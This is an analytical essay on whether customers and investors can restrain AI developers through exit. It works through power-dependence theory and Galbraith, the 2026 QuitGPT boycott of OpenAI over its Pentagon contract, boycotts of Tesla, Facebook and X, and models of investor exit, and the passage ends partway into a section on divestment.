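# Can customers and investors still restrain an AI developer that no longer needs their money?

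## How can leaving restrain a company, and when does it fail to?

Market discipline is the pressure on a company's conduct that comes from the money it would lose if its customers or investors left. Customers leave by cancelling, switching to a rival or not buying again. Investors leave by selling their shares or refusing to put in more money. Both are kinds of exit, which the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted in 1970 with voice, the attempt to change an organisation from within by complaining or voting.

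Exit matters even to people with no interest in a company's profits, because it can help hold the company accountable. Accountability means that someone can demand an explanation from a power holder and penalize it if it falls short. Customers who leave penalize the company but rarely get an explanation, since the company doesn't owe them one and may never learn why they left. Large investors are better placed to get one because they can ask questions before they invest.

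Companies that build highly capable AI systems currently need a lot of money from customers and investors, who can threaten to withhold it. In the future, AI systems that do paid work might earn enough to cover their developer's costs, or a rich parent company or a state might cover them. Whoever controls the AI and decides how to use it (the AI holder, here usually the developer) might then be able to ignore people who threaten to leave. Most of the ideas for analyzing this problem come from the sociology and economics of the 1960s and 1970s.

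A threat to a company works only if it affects the controller, the person or group whose decisions bind the company, regardless of who owns the shares. In big corporations, owners and controllers have long been different people. Adolf Berle, a lawyer who had written about this split since the 1930s, pointed out in a 1965 lecture (the SEC Historical Society's *Lecture #4*) that a thousand stockholders, let alone a million, cannot run a company, and that a few directors and the executive they choose run it instead. When customers leave, the shareholders bear the loss first. The loss affects the controllers only if they own shares, fear dismissal or had plans for the money.

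### Power as the other side of dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group powerful as if power were a personal trait. Somebody may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so "X has power" means little until one adds over whom. Emerson, a sociologist, defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and argued that it equals B's dependence on A:

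P(A over B) = D(B on A)

In Emerson's account, B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A can grant or refuse, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. In one of his examples, someone building a house depends on a lender to the extent that the house matters to them and other lenders are scarce. Emerson left the exact formula to later research.

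Customers' power over a company equals the company's dependence on their money. The customers may depend on the company too, and even when the dependence is equal, each side can have a lot of power over the other. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) gives the example of General Motors, which could not easily buy car bodies in volume from anyone but Fisher Body, while Fisher had no other buyer of comparable size.

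Emerson listed four ways in which the weaker party in a relationship can reduce the imbalance of power. A company that is weaker than its customers can want their money less, find money elsewhere, make the customers want its product more, or leave them without another supplier. Customers facing a strong company can use the same methods. One subscriber's departure matters little to a firm with millions of others, but a boycott (organised customer exit meant to change a company's conduct) threatens to take the others away as well. Emerson's own evidence came from two experiments on small groups, which are quite different from corporations. Members conformed more when they had more invested in the group and less when other groups accepted them.

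*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) applied the idea to organisations as resource dependence theory. AcaWiki's summary of the book gives three tests of how dependent an organisation is on whoever supplies a resource: how important the resource is, how few suppliers control it, and how much discretion they have over who gets it. TheorizeIt's *Resource dependency theory* replaces concentrated control with the availability of alternatives, which is much the same test. Discretion is the easiest to overlook. A customer with three years left on a contract, or a fund required to hold every share in an index, supplies money the company needs but cannot threaten to withdraw it.

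In *Resource Dependence Theory*, Nienhüser (2008) reports that Pfeffer and Salancik measured importance by whether the organisation could keep functioning without the resource, or without a market for its output. An input can therefore be important even if it makes up a tiny share of costs. A large reserve can make even a vital supplier less threatening.

On this account, managers want their organisation to survive and want to run it without interference, so they always have a reason to escape dependence. If they give in to one demand, Nienhüser explains, outsiders will see that it worked and make another. Davis and Cobb rank the alternatives by how much freedom managers give up, starting with the least: keeping several suppliers, growing too large for a government to let fail, forming alliances, giving an important supplier or customer a seat on the board, and merging with the organisation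 they depend on.

The evidence for this theory is uneven. Nienhüser judged it well confirmed. Davis and Cobb were more cautious, because the original studies of mergers and shared directors compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for the firms within them. For example, Pfeffer and Salancik found many shared directors among "competitors", although American law had forbidden competitors to share directors since 1914. The statistics probably grouped drug makers with paint makers, which do not compete. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) took up Pfeffer's own complaint that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor. These criticisms mainly weaken the theory's predictions about mergers and boards. The three tests are still good questions to ask about a particular company, but they don't provide a forecast.

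### When the threat deters

One thing the theory lacks is a rule for when a company will give way. Pfeffer and Salancik described many forms of compliance and evasion, but, as Nienhüser notes, they did not work out systematically which circumstances lead to which. A rough inequality can stand in for such a rule, as an illustration only. Suppose some course of conduct is worth B to the controller. Exit deters it only if

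p × L × w > B

Here p is the chance that people leave because of the conduct, L is the money the company loses if they do, and w is the value the controller puts on each dollar lost, in the same units as B.

Suppose a controller would like to skip a slow safety review. Releasing the product early is worth $30 million to the controller, but there is a 40% chance that customers who bring in $200 million will leave. If the controller values a dollar of revenue at a full dollar, w is 1 and the threat weighs 0.4 × $200 million × 1 = $80 million. That is more than $30 million, so the review goes ahead. If the controller values a dollar of revenue at 25 cents, the threat weighs $20 million and the controller skips the review, even though the customers are just as angry and just as likely to leave.

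With p fixed at 40%, the table shows how large a loss customers would have to threaten as w falls, for conduct worth $30 million and for conduct worth $300 million.

| Value of a dollar to the controller (w) | Weight of a $200 million threat | Loss needed to deter if B is $30 million | Loss needed to deter if B is $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 million | over $75 million | over $750 million |
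| 0.5 | $40 million | over $150 million | over $1.5 billion |
| 0.25 | $20 million | over $300 million | over $3 billion |
| 0.1 | $8 million | over $750 million | over $7.5 billion |
| 0.01 | $0.8 million | over $7.5 billion | over $75 billion |
| 0 | nothing | no sum is enough | no sum is enough |

The threat of leaving is also limited, because a company cannot lose more than all its outside money and p cannot exceed 1. If a firm takes in $1 billion a year and w is 0.1, the certain loss of every customer for a year counts as a $100 million loss to the controller, who will go ahead with anything worth more than that. B has no such limit, and for an AI holder it might include a lasting lead over rivals or influence over a government, which some controllers would value far more than income.

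The inequality simplifies in at least two ways. It treats w as fixed, but most controllers value the last dollar before bankruptcy far more than a dollar of surplus, so a threat to the company's existence can restrain them when a threat to its profits does not. It also leaves out that the controller has to guess p, and that the company's own behaviour can change it. Some of the evasions that Nienhüser takes from Pfeffer and Salancik work by changing p: creating the illusion of having met a demand, controlling information, or helping to write the criteria by which outsiders judge. If the company keeps customers from learning about the skipped review, for example, they have no reason to leave over it. *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing*, a set of lecture notes on Pfeffer and Salancik's book, sums up most of these strategies as guile.

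### What "no longer needs revenue" can mean

People who say a company no longer needs revenue may mean any of three things, each of which affects the inequality differently.

They may mean that the company needs no money from one particular group. It still depends on outside money but could replace that group, so L, the loss that remains after it has found replacements, is small. This is Emerson's remedy of finding other sources, and it frees the company only from that group. Scott and Davis, in a textbook on organisations, stress that power varies from one exchange partner to another, so a firm can be weak towards its suppliers and strong towards its buyers. A developer that replaces a million subscribers with one giant corporate client can ignore the subscribers but now depends on the client.

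They may mean that the company could keep running even if nobody outside bought from it, lent to it or invested in it. Pfeffer and Salancik's test of importance applies here. Exit can no longer threaten the company's survival, but it can still hurt, because a company may want money it does not need, whether to grow faster, pay for a larger project or make its owners richer. In that case w is lower than it was but well above zero.

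Or they may mean that the controller does not care about money, so that w is close to zero. Emerson called this motivational withdrawal. It is rarer than it sounds, because a founder with no taste for wealth may still have a purpose that requires computer chips, electricity and staff, and will value money highly for as long as it is the way to get them. Such a founder is indifferent to losing revenue only if money has also stopped being useful, either because the founder has more than any plan could use or because the things money used to buy now come some other way.

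### Galbraith's self-financing corporation

People feared long before AI that a company could earn enough to escape outside control. In *The New Industrial State*, Galbraith (1967) argued that the largest American corporations had already escaped control by investors. Modern products take years and large sums to develop, so managers cannot leave the supply of capital to chance. A lender may refuse just when a mistake has made the company's need most urgent, and a lender who agrees gains the right to ask what the company is doing with the money. Managers avoid both problems by using retained earnings, the profits that a company keeps instead of paying out, because no banker can withhold that money or attach conditions to it.

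Galbraith thought this shift had changed the character of capitalism as much as almost anything else, and figures in a later edition show why. In 1976 American businesses saved $198 billion, while individuals saved only $78 billion. In 21 of the 23 years from 1954 to 1976, no more than four of the hundred biggest industrial companies lost money. Shareholders' votes had little effect, and selling their shares did not by itself take cash out of the company. Power had passed to the large body of managers and specialists whose knowledge goes into a big firm's decisions, which Galbraith called the technostructure.

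Galbraith conceded two limits to his argument. If earnings failed, the company had to go back to bankers, who could then insist on answers. A low share price also exposed all but the very largest firms to takeover. The argument depends on customers too, since retained earnings come from what they pay. Galbraith therefore also had to claim that big firms could manage demand through their size and advertising. General Motors could set its prices knowing that no single buyer could force a change by leaving.

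Economists attacked both halves of Galbraith's argument. Friedman (1977), in *Friedman on Galbraith*, replied that if managers make less profit than they could, the share price will fall, giving somebody a reason to buy the company and replace them. He thought Galbraith's picture best fitted nationalised industries, which had no shares on the stock market. The free-market institute that published Friedman's lecture printed extracts from other critics with it. It no doubt chose damaging ones, but some have real content. Frank McFadzean of the oil company Shell reported that none of its forecasts had ever been right. Harold Demsetz looked for the stability Galbraith attributed to large firms, but found that shares in 13 large defence contractors were about 21% riskier than randomly chosen portfolios between 1949 and 1964. Robert Solow, who was more sympathetic to Galbraith's politics, thought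 the evidence on whether managers neglect profit was not clear-cut, but saw no sign in it that the orthodox view was badly wrong.

Galbraith's view of takeovers did not hold up in the 1980s. Jensen, in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, counted 63 American deals worth more than $1 billion in 1985 and 1986, compared with seven in all the years before 1980. Davis and Cobb report that nearly a third of the 500 largest companies of 1980 faced takeover or break-up during the decade. Fifty years after Galbraith's book appeared, Digitopoly (2017) concluded that his worries had been largely wrong. James K. Galbraith, an economist and Galbraith's son, had argued in a 2007 foreword to the book that the claim about finance was correct when his father made it, and that the very high interest rates of the early 1980s then returned power to the banks.

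That defence drops the claim that the escape is permanent but keeps the mechanism, which Galbraith's opponents also accepted. Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that capital markets monitor managers who have to raise new capital, and that managers who finance projects internally avoid this monitoring. His remedy was to make managers pay out the cash.

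Takeovers are a poor substitute for the discipline that worried customers or investors want. A bidder needs shares with enough votes to take control, and cannot get them if a founder holds them and refuses to sell. Bidders also want profit, so takeovers mainly threaten wasteful managers. A bidder has no reason to step in when a company's conduct harms outsiders but makes money.

The objection most relevant to AI came from James Meade, another economist excerpted by Friedman's publisher. Meade agreed that control had passed from owners to the managers and specialists Galbraith called the technostructure, and that they had less direct interest in profit. But he argued that fast growth requires high profit, so managers who care only about growth will still behave much like managers who care about money. Galbraith's corporations could not avoid this need for profit, because they had to buy steel,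 machines and labour. An AI developer could avoid it only to the extent that its own systems could supply what it now has to buy.

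## When have departing customers changed what a company does?

A developer that no longer needs its customers' money would escape a restraint only if customers restrain developers now. The best evidence from AI comes from February and March 2026, when users left ChatGPT over a military contract and its maker, OpenAI, rewrote part of the contract within days. The departures may not explain the change, because other people were also pressing OpenAI and the company stood to lose little money.

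### The QuitGPT boycott

The campaign, called QuitGPT, began before the contract existed. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traced it to public records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. On its website, QuitGPT promised to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to stop funding Trump, the Republicans and the technology industry's political funds. At that stage the organisers reported about 17,000 pledges to cancel.

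The Pentagon then gave the campaign a much bigger audience. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February the government broke with the company. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement, valued at up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the deal contained the same limits Anthropic had wanted, but many users didn't believe him.

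On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). The average daily change over the previous month was 9%. One-star reviews rose 775%. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store, up from 124th a month earlier.

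These figures are rates of change, and Lee did not say how many people they represent. Deleting an app also does not cancel a subscription. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell 13% that Saturday, but people probably use a work tool less at weekends. Over the week, the number fell only 2%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

The campaign's own count is even harder to interpret because it combines different kinds of action. When it stood at 1.5 million, Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* reported that it covered people who had cancelled a subscription, shared boycott messages or signed up on the website. It soon passed 2.5 million, and FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) described the same mixture. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*, a commentary by someone who had cancelled, put paid cancellations alone at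 1.5 million. That number is unconfirmed and may really be the campaign's earlier total for all actions, which was also 1.5 million.

Even so, the count can set an upper bound on the lost revenue. If all 2.5 million participants had been paying $20 a month and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost $600 million (2.5 million × $20 × 12). At the end of March, OpenAI (2026) reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, so the loss would have been 2.5% of revenue. The table adds two smaller cases, one based on MediaPost's figure and the other on the 5% ratio of paying to free users that Alberto (2026) used for his own estimate in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*

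| Participants who paid and cancelled | Revenue lost in a year | Share of OpenAI's annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All 2.5 million | $600 million | 2.5% |
| 1.5 million | $360 million | 1.5% |
| 125,000 (5%) | $30 million | about 0.1% |

The last row is probably too low, because people who join a boycott of a product are more likely than average to have been paying for it. In Alberto's own scenario, 10 million people left, including 500,000 who had been paying. OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. Over a full year, that would be 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026. Alberto called the loss a rounding error.

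Subscription losses can also be compared with the Pentagon contract instead of total revenue. If about 830,000 subscribers, a third of the claimed participants, had left for a year, OpenAI would have lost as much as the contract's maximum value. A boycott too small to threaten a company can therefore still make one decision unprofitable. But OpenAI surely valued the contract for more than its revenue, since it also brought a relationship with the government.

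### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published the main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon could use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) identified the gap in this wording. Data brokers sell location records, browsing histories and financial details, and the rule on "private information" arguably did not cover data that anyone could buy.

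On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced new language for its Pentagon deal that ruled out intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Altman told employees that the company had been wrong to rush its announcement of the deal, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides had not yet formally signed the new terms when Axios reported them.

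The change was real but narrow. OpenAI kept the contract, including the phrase about all lawful purposes. The new clauses forbid surveillance that is "intentional" or "deliberate", so the two sides could still argue about whether they cover monitoring that happens as a by-product of another task.

It is also hard to tell how much of the change customers caused. The Decoder reports that OpenAI faced pressure from both its own employees' public criticism and the cancellations before the change. Altman wrote the apology for staff first, then shared it publicly. OpenAI said it added the new clauses to make its principles clear, and did not mention lost users. The Pentagon also had a reason to agree, since it was assuring people that it did not want to spy on Americans.

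For these reasons, OpenAI lost little by conceding. It gave up a use of its models that it said it had never meant to allow. In the inequality p × L × w > B, this means that B, the value of the conduct to the controller, was close to zero, and even a small threat could outweigh it. The episode is therefore weak evidence that customers could have made OpenAI abandon the contract altogether.

QuitGPT's original demand seems to have failed. The Information reported that the Brockmans had given $25 million to MAGA Inc. and another $50 million to Leading the Future, a fund that fights state regulation of AI. QuitGPT's organisers later started a second campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, which asks politicians to refuse that fund's money. This suggests that the donors had not given in.

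### What happened to ChatGPT afterwards

The new clauses did not stop people leaving. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, at roughly 200% above their average. Claude led in daily downloads only from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT led every day from then until at least June, when the report came out, though by less than before.

Meanwhile ChatGPT kept growing. Its app reached a billion monthly users in May. At the end of July, CTV News reported, OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, up from 900 million a week in late February. By 29 September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put weekly users at 1.2 billion, though this may include people who use only the company's other products. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) noted that the company had hoped to reach a billion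 by the end of 2025, so it had already missed the target when the boycott began. OpenAI's revenue did stall in late 2026, but many months after the Pentagon deal.

ChatGPT's market share fell even as its audience grew. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put its share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps at 38.7% in March, ChatGPT's fourth monthly fall in a row, while Claude's jumped from about 4% to 10%. Alberto cites a longer decline for ChatGPT, from 69.1% of the US app market in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Claude had been gaining too, and entered the App Store's top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in February. The boycott probably sped up a shift that competition had started, but nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

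Some of the new Claude users kept using ChatGPT. ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's finding that Americans who installed Claude early in the year used ChatGPT only 5% less a month later. Surveys by the research group Epoch AI also suggest a modest shift, with the share of US adults who had used Claude in the past week rising from 3.0% to 4.3% over March and April. That was a large gain for Anthropic, and having a stronger rival may matter more to OpenAI in the long run than the cancelled subscriptions.

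### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI had given way to its users faster and more completely seven months earlier. On 7 August 2025 it launched its GPT-5 model and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner and protested loudly, some threatening to cancel. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and he did.

The users wanted GPT-4o back, so this was not a boycott meant to change a company's conduct. OpenAI could please them and protect its income by restoring the model. No rival sold GPT-4o, so users could not get it by switching companies. They got their way mostly by complaining, though the possibility that they would leave added some pressure.

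The reprieve lasted six months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That was still a great many people, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, but too few to make the company keep a model it wanted to drop. The case shows how responsive a developer can be when customers dislike its product, but people who object to what a developer does to others, as QuitGPT's supporters did, are asking it to give up something it may profit from.

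### Why companies give in to boycotts

In boycotts outside AI, too, publicity often matters more than lost sales. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, the sociologist Brayden King (2008) studied boycotts of American companies that national newspapers had covered between 1990 and 2005. He looked at which companies publicly conceded something, and compared the press attention each boycott drew with the company's earlier trends in sales and reputation.

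Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got more coverage, and coverage had the most effect on companies whose reputations were already declining. King has since estimated that roughly a quarter of boycotts that reach the national press succeed, and argues that the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying is a poor predictor of success. In related work, King found that a target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage.

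The success rate for all boycotts must be lower, because most never get into a national newspaper and so were left out of the sample. Reporters may also prefer boycotts that already look likely to win, which would make coverage seem more effective than it is. A concession can also be small, as OpenAI's was.

King's results fit QuitGPT fairly well. The campaign got heavy press coverage, and its target was already losing market share and had just had an embarrassing week. A much broader campaign of the same period did worse. "Resist and Unsubscribe", started by the marketing professor Scott Galloway, asked people to drop a list of technology companies. Its website claimed that the companies had lost about $248 million on an annualised basis, an estimate that Fortune (2026) had not verified. That is very little when spread over companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Galloway,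 who had been reading about economic strikes, told the magazine that most of them don't work.

If departing customers influence a company mainly through bad publicity, they might still have some power over a developer that didn't need their money, because bad publicity also reaches employees, regulators and future business partners. But this works only if whoever controls the company cares what those people think, and the next three cases suggest that some controllers care very little.

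### Three companies that did not give way

Tesla lost many customers over the politics of its chief executive, Elon Musk. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), the Yale economists Gillingham, Kotchen, Levinsohn and Nalebuff used monthly vehicle registrations to compare how Tesla's sales changed in more and less Democratic counties after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. They estimated that without the political effect, Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more cars in the United States by April 2025, 67% to 83% more than it did. They also estimated that the effect raised other makers' electric and hybrid sales by 17% to 22%.

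The estimate depends on Tesla's sales in Democratic and Republican counties otherwise following similar paths. If Democratic buyers also tired of Tesla's ageing models sooner, politics would not explain all of the loss. Even half the estimated effect would be far larger than any loss QuitGPT could have caused OpenAI.

Tesla's shareholders hardly seemed to mind losing customers. The share price fell by about half between December 2024 and the spring of 2025, but it recovered and ended 2025 about 11% above where it started the year, although Tesla delivered nearly 9% fewer cars than in 2024. In November, more than three quarters of the votes cast approved a pay package for Musk worth up to about $1 trillion in shares. Investors were paying for the robotaxis and robots that Musk promised, so falling car sales did little to reduce his wealth, even though his conduct had driven the buyers away.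 Musk did cut back on government work in the spring of 2025, after Tesla's quarterly profit had dropped 71%, but his appointment was temporary and nearly over anyway.

In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies, including some of the world's best-known brands, stopped buying advertisements on Facebook in a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit, which aimed to make it act against hateful posts. But Facebook had over 8 million advertisers, and the analytics firm Pathmatics estimated that the 100 biggest-spending brands had supplied only about 6% of its advertising revenue in 2019. Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled a majority of shareholder votes, told employees that the company would not change its policies because of a threat to a small percentage of its revenue, and predicted that the advertisers would soon be back. Revenue in the quarter that included the boycott was 22% higher than a year earlier.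 Facebook did agree to label some rule-breaking posts by politicians and to hire a senior executive for civil rights, which again suggests that embarrassment can win modest changes without much financial damage.

Advertisers had far more power at Twitter, which Musk renamed X. Advertising brought in about 90% of the company's revenue in 2021, and large brands bought much of it. Many of them left after Musk took over, and in July 2023 he said advertising revenue had roughly halved. Apple, Disney, IBM and others suspended their spending that November after he endorsed an antisemitic post. Musk called his own post perhaps the worst he had ever written, but he swore at the departing advertisers and said on the same occasion that their boycott might kill the company.

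In August 2024, X sued an advertising industry group and several of its members, accusing them of an illegal boycott. The group shut down its brand-safety initiative within days. In March 2025, Musk's AI company, xAI, acquired X in a deal that valued X at $33 billion after debt. Advertisers had inflicted about as much damage as customers ever can (an enormous L in the inequality), but Musk absorbed it because he was rich enough and cared more about other things (a small w).

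These cases suggest that departing customers have more influence when a few of them supply most of the money, as at X and unlike at Facebook, and still more when whoever controls the company minds losing it. Boycotters also need somewhere else to go and an easy way to leave. The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT whom Alberto quotes, said the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023 each had a clear target and plenty of good alternatives. Tesla's buyers had alternatives too, so these conditions allow customers to hurt a company but don't guarantee that it will respond.

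### How easily can AI customers leave?

Individuals can leave ChatGPT easily. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that the leading models are largely interchangeable, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier, and that a cheaper open model will do for a growing share of tasks. Businesses that buy raw access to a model can use routing software to send the same request to a different supplier. One in five chatbot users already had more than one app, according to Alberto, and Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing a user's stored memories into Claude.

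A rival that performs as well is useful to a boycotter only if it behaves differently, and competition over quality and price does not guarantee that it will. People who objected to OpenAI's contract could switch to Claude because Anthropic had just turned down the Pentagon's terms. If every leading developer had accepted them, switching would have punished OpenAI without supporting a better alternative, and customers would have had much less reason to do it.

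Habit also keeps people where they are. Apptopia (2026) measured monthly churn in February at 25% for ChatGPT and 36% for Claude, so casual users come and go in large numbers. But Apptopia (2026) also found, in data up to April, that the heaviest users of AI apps almost never quit altogether. They made up only 8.5% of users, though the group was growing fast and is presumably the most willing to pay.

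For businesses, by contrast, developers are working to make leaving harder. Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of plain model access down towards its cost, so developers that want lasting profits have to sell something customers cannot easily replace. An assistant that a company has used for two years holds the company's documents, past conversations, custom instructions and working procedures. The company could switch models in an afternoon but still lose most of what made the assistant useful. Employees also get used to one supplier's tools and may forget how to do the work unaided.

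Narayanan and Kapur's most extreme example is the AI "digital worker", such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026. If every team has one and it picks up knowledge that nobody has written down, the company in effect cannot get rid of it.

Contracts also discourage customers from leaving. A business that has signed for several years, promised a minimum spend or paid in advance may have little to gain from leaving early. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's September conference, lists a marketplace where companies can use money they have already committed to OpenAI to buy software from 32 partners. This makes companies more comfortable committing a large sum, and it gives them another set of products to deal with before they can leave. Google and Microsoft can do something similar by including AI in office software that a business already pays for.

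Lock-in of this kind weakens exit even if the developer still depends on revenue. If customers cannot realistically leave, p is close to zero and their disapproval costs the developer nothing. This matches Emerson's fourth remedy for the weaker party, which is to leave the other side without another supplier. Such lock-in is also a much nearer prospect than AI systems that earn enough to support their developer. OpenAI said in March 2026 that businesses supplied more than 40% of its revenue and would supply about half by the end of the year, so a growing share of its income comes from the customers it can lock in most firmly.

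None of this is settled. Narayanan and Kapur themselves doubt that contractual lock-in will last, because experienced corporate buyers will insist on being able to take their data with them and competition authorities can easily spot restrictive terms. Shared technical standards could also keep the software around the model simple enough to replace. Big corporate customers are the concentrated buyers that the Facebook boycott lacked, and one of them can privately ask for a change in conduct before it signs a contract. But it may use that bargaining power to get a lower price instead of asking for changes on surveillance or safety testing.

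## What does it cost a company when investors leave?

A company loses revenue when a customer cancels, but it loses no money when an investor sells a share, because the buyer pays for it. On a Friday in November 2026, days after Anthropic went public, its shares fell almost to the $83 the company had sold them for, then closed at $88.91. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that investors were trading with one another, and the trades did not change how much Anthropic had raised.

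Anthropic raised its money in the primary market, where a company raises cash by issuing new shares or taking out loans. Investors then trade those shares among themselves in the secondary market. They can keep cash from the company only by refusing to invest in the primary market. Before a company lists its shares, refusing is nearly the only way investors can leave. After the listing, they can sell on any trading day, but the company may go for years without asking them for more money.

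### How a lower share price can hurt

Selling can still hurt the company if it lowers the share price. Suppose a company has 1 billion shares worth $100 each, and determined sellers drive the price to $80.

When investors leave, the most direct damage is a higher cost of capital, the return investors require before they will fund a company. Suppose a company has 1 billion shares and the departures cut its share price by 20%, from $100 to $80. To raise $8 billion, it must now issue 100 million new shares instead of 80 million, which leaves the existing owners with 90.9% of the company instead of 92.6%. That is a fairly small penalty for a 20% fall in the price, and it disappears if the company can pay for its plans out of earnings, as Galbraith thought big corporations did.

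A company can also use its shares to buy other companies. If its share price falls from $100 to $80, a $4 billion purchase takes 50 million shares instead of 40 million, and the target's owners may not want shares that are falling. This isn't a problem for a company that can pay in cash or doesn't want to buy other companies.

Technology companies pay many of their employees partly in shares. When the share price falls, the employees' holdings lose value, and the company has to offer more shares or cash to stay competitive as an employer. Some of its best people may leave for a rival whose shares are rising. This pressure is weaker if the company pays in cash, and it would weaken further if the company needed fewer people.

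Lenders watch the share price too, since a borrower with valuable shares can sell some to repay a loan. After a fall, they may charge more interest or ask for more security. A company without debt need not worry about this. A supplier that also lends to its customer may well keep lending when a bank would stop, because it profits from the customer's spending. Broadcom, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance the payments for it and, Zinner reports, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November.

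A low price also invites the takeovers that Friedman counted on, unless the people in charge hold enough votes to refuse any bid.

Finally, a controller loses money when the share price falls, but only if they own shares. In the example, a founder with a tenth of the company loses $2 billion when the price falls to $80, and one who has borrowed against the shares may have to sell some. This restrains only founders who care about the loss. Musk, for example, did not change his politics when Tesla's shares halved.

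### The threat to sell

Investors may not have to sell at all if managers expect them to and fear the result. Admati and Pfleiderer (2009), in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism*, modelled this threat. Their model has a manager who can do something that benefits the manager but lowers the value of the company, and a large shareholder who finds out before the rest of the market. If the manager goes ahead, the manager's payoff is

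ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + β

P₁ is today's share price, P₂ is the later price once everyone knows what happened, and β is the private benefit. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ are how much the manager gains from each extra dollar on P₁ and P₂ respectively, and they depend on things like bonuses and when the manager can sell shares.

The large shareholder wants to sell before the bad news comes out. Other investors see the sale but cannot be sure what it means, because the shareholder sometimes sells for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. They therefore mark the price down only part of the way. Let δ be the damage to the company's value, θ the chance of an unrelated sale, and G the difference between today's price if the shareholder holds and today's price if the shareholder sells. The manager behaves if

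ω₁(1 − θ)G + ω₂δ > β

The factor (1 − θ) appears because an investor sometimes sells even when the manager behaves well, so good conduct does not guarantee the higher price.

Suppose the misconduct would destroy $6 billion of the company's value and is worth $10 million to the manager. Investors think one manager in four would do it, and that the shareholder has a one-in-three chance of selling for unrelated reasons. When the shareholder sells, misconduct is then as likely as not, so investors lower their valuation of the company by half of the $6 billion, and G is $3 billion. Misconduct lowers today's value by $2 billion on average (two thirds of $3 billion).

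If the manager gains $3 for every $1,000 of today's value and $1 for every $1,000 of the later value, misconduct costs the manager $6 million now and $6 million later. That $12 million total exceeds the $10 million benefit, so the manager avoids the misconduct. At $1 per $1,000 of today's value, the total is only $8 million and the manager goes ahead. If the manager gains nothing on today's value, the shareholder's threat adds nothing to the $6 million loss on the later value.

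The threat is therefore proportional to ω₁, which plays a similar role here to w, the controller's value for a dollar, in the earlier inequality for exit in general. Many companies make executives hold their shares for years to encourage long-term thinking. In this model, that policy also makes executives less afraid of a shareholder who sells today. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience, in effect asking them to judge it by P₂.

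The threat to sell also has to be credible. Dasgupta and Piacentino show in *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows* that it loses credibility when the large shareholder is a fund manager competing for clients' money, because selling a big holding may make the fund look as though it chose badly. Fund managers with more of their own money at stake use the threat more effectively.

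Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) observe in *Exit versus Voice* that the investors in Admati and Pfleiderer's model are purely selfish, which is a more basic limit. Like takeover bidders, these investors act against waste but not against profitable conduct that harms outsiders. People who want to restrain an AI developer for the sake of outsiders need investors who will accept lower returns, and the research on divestment is largely about how many it would take.

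### What divestment has achieved

Divestment means selling shares, or refusing to hold them, because of what a company does. The best-known campaign targeted companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) studied how markets responded when legislators or shareholders announced new pressure and when companies announced they were leaving the country. They found little discernible effect on the value of the banks and corporations involved, or on South African financial markets.

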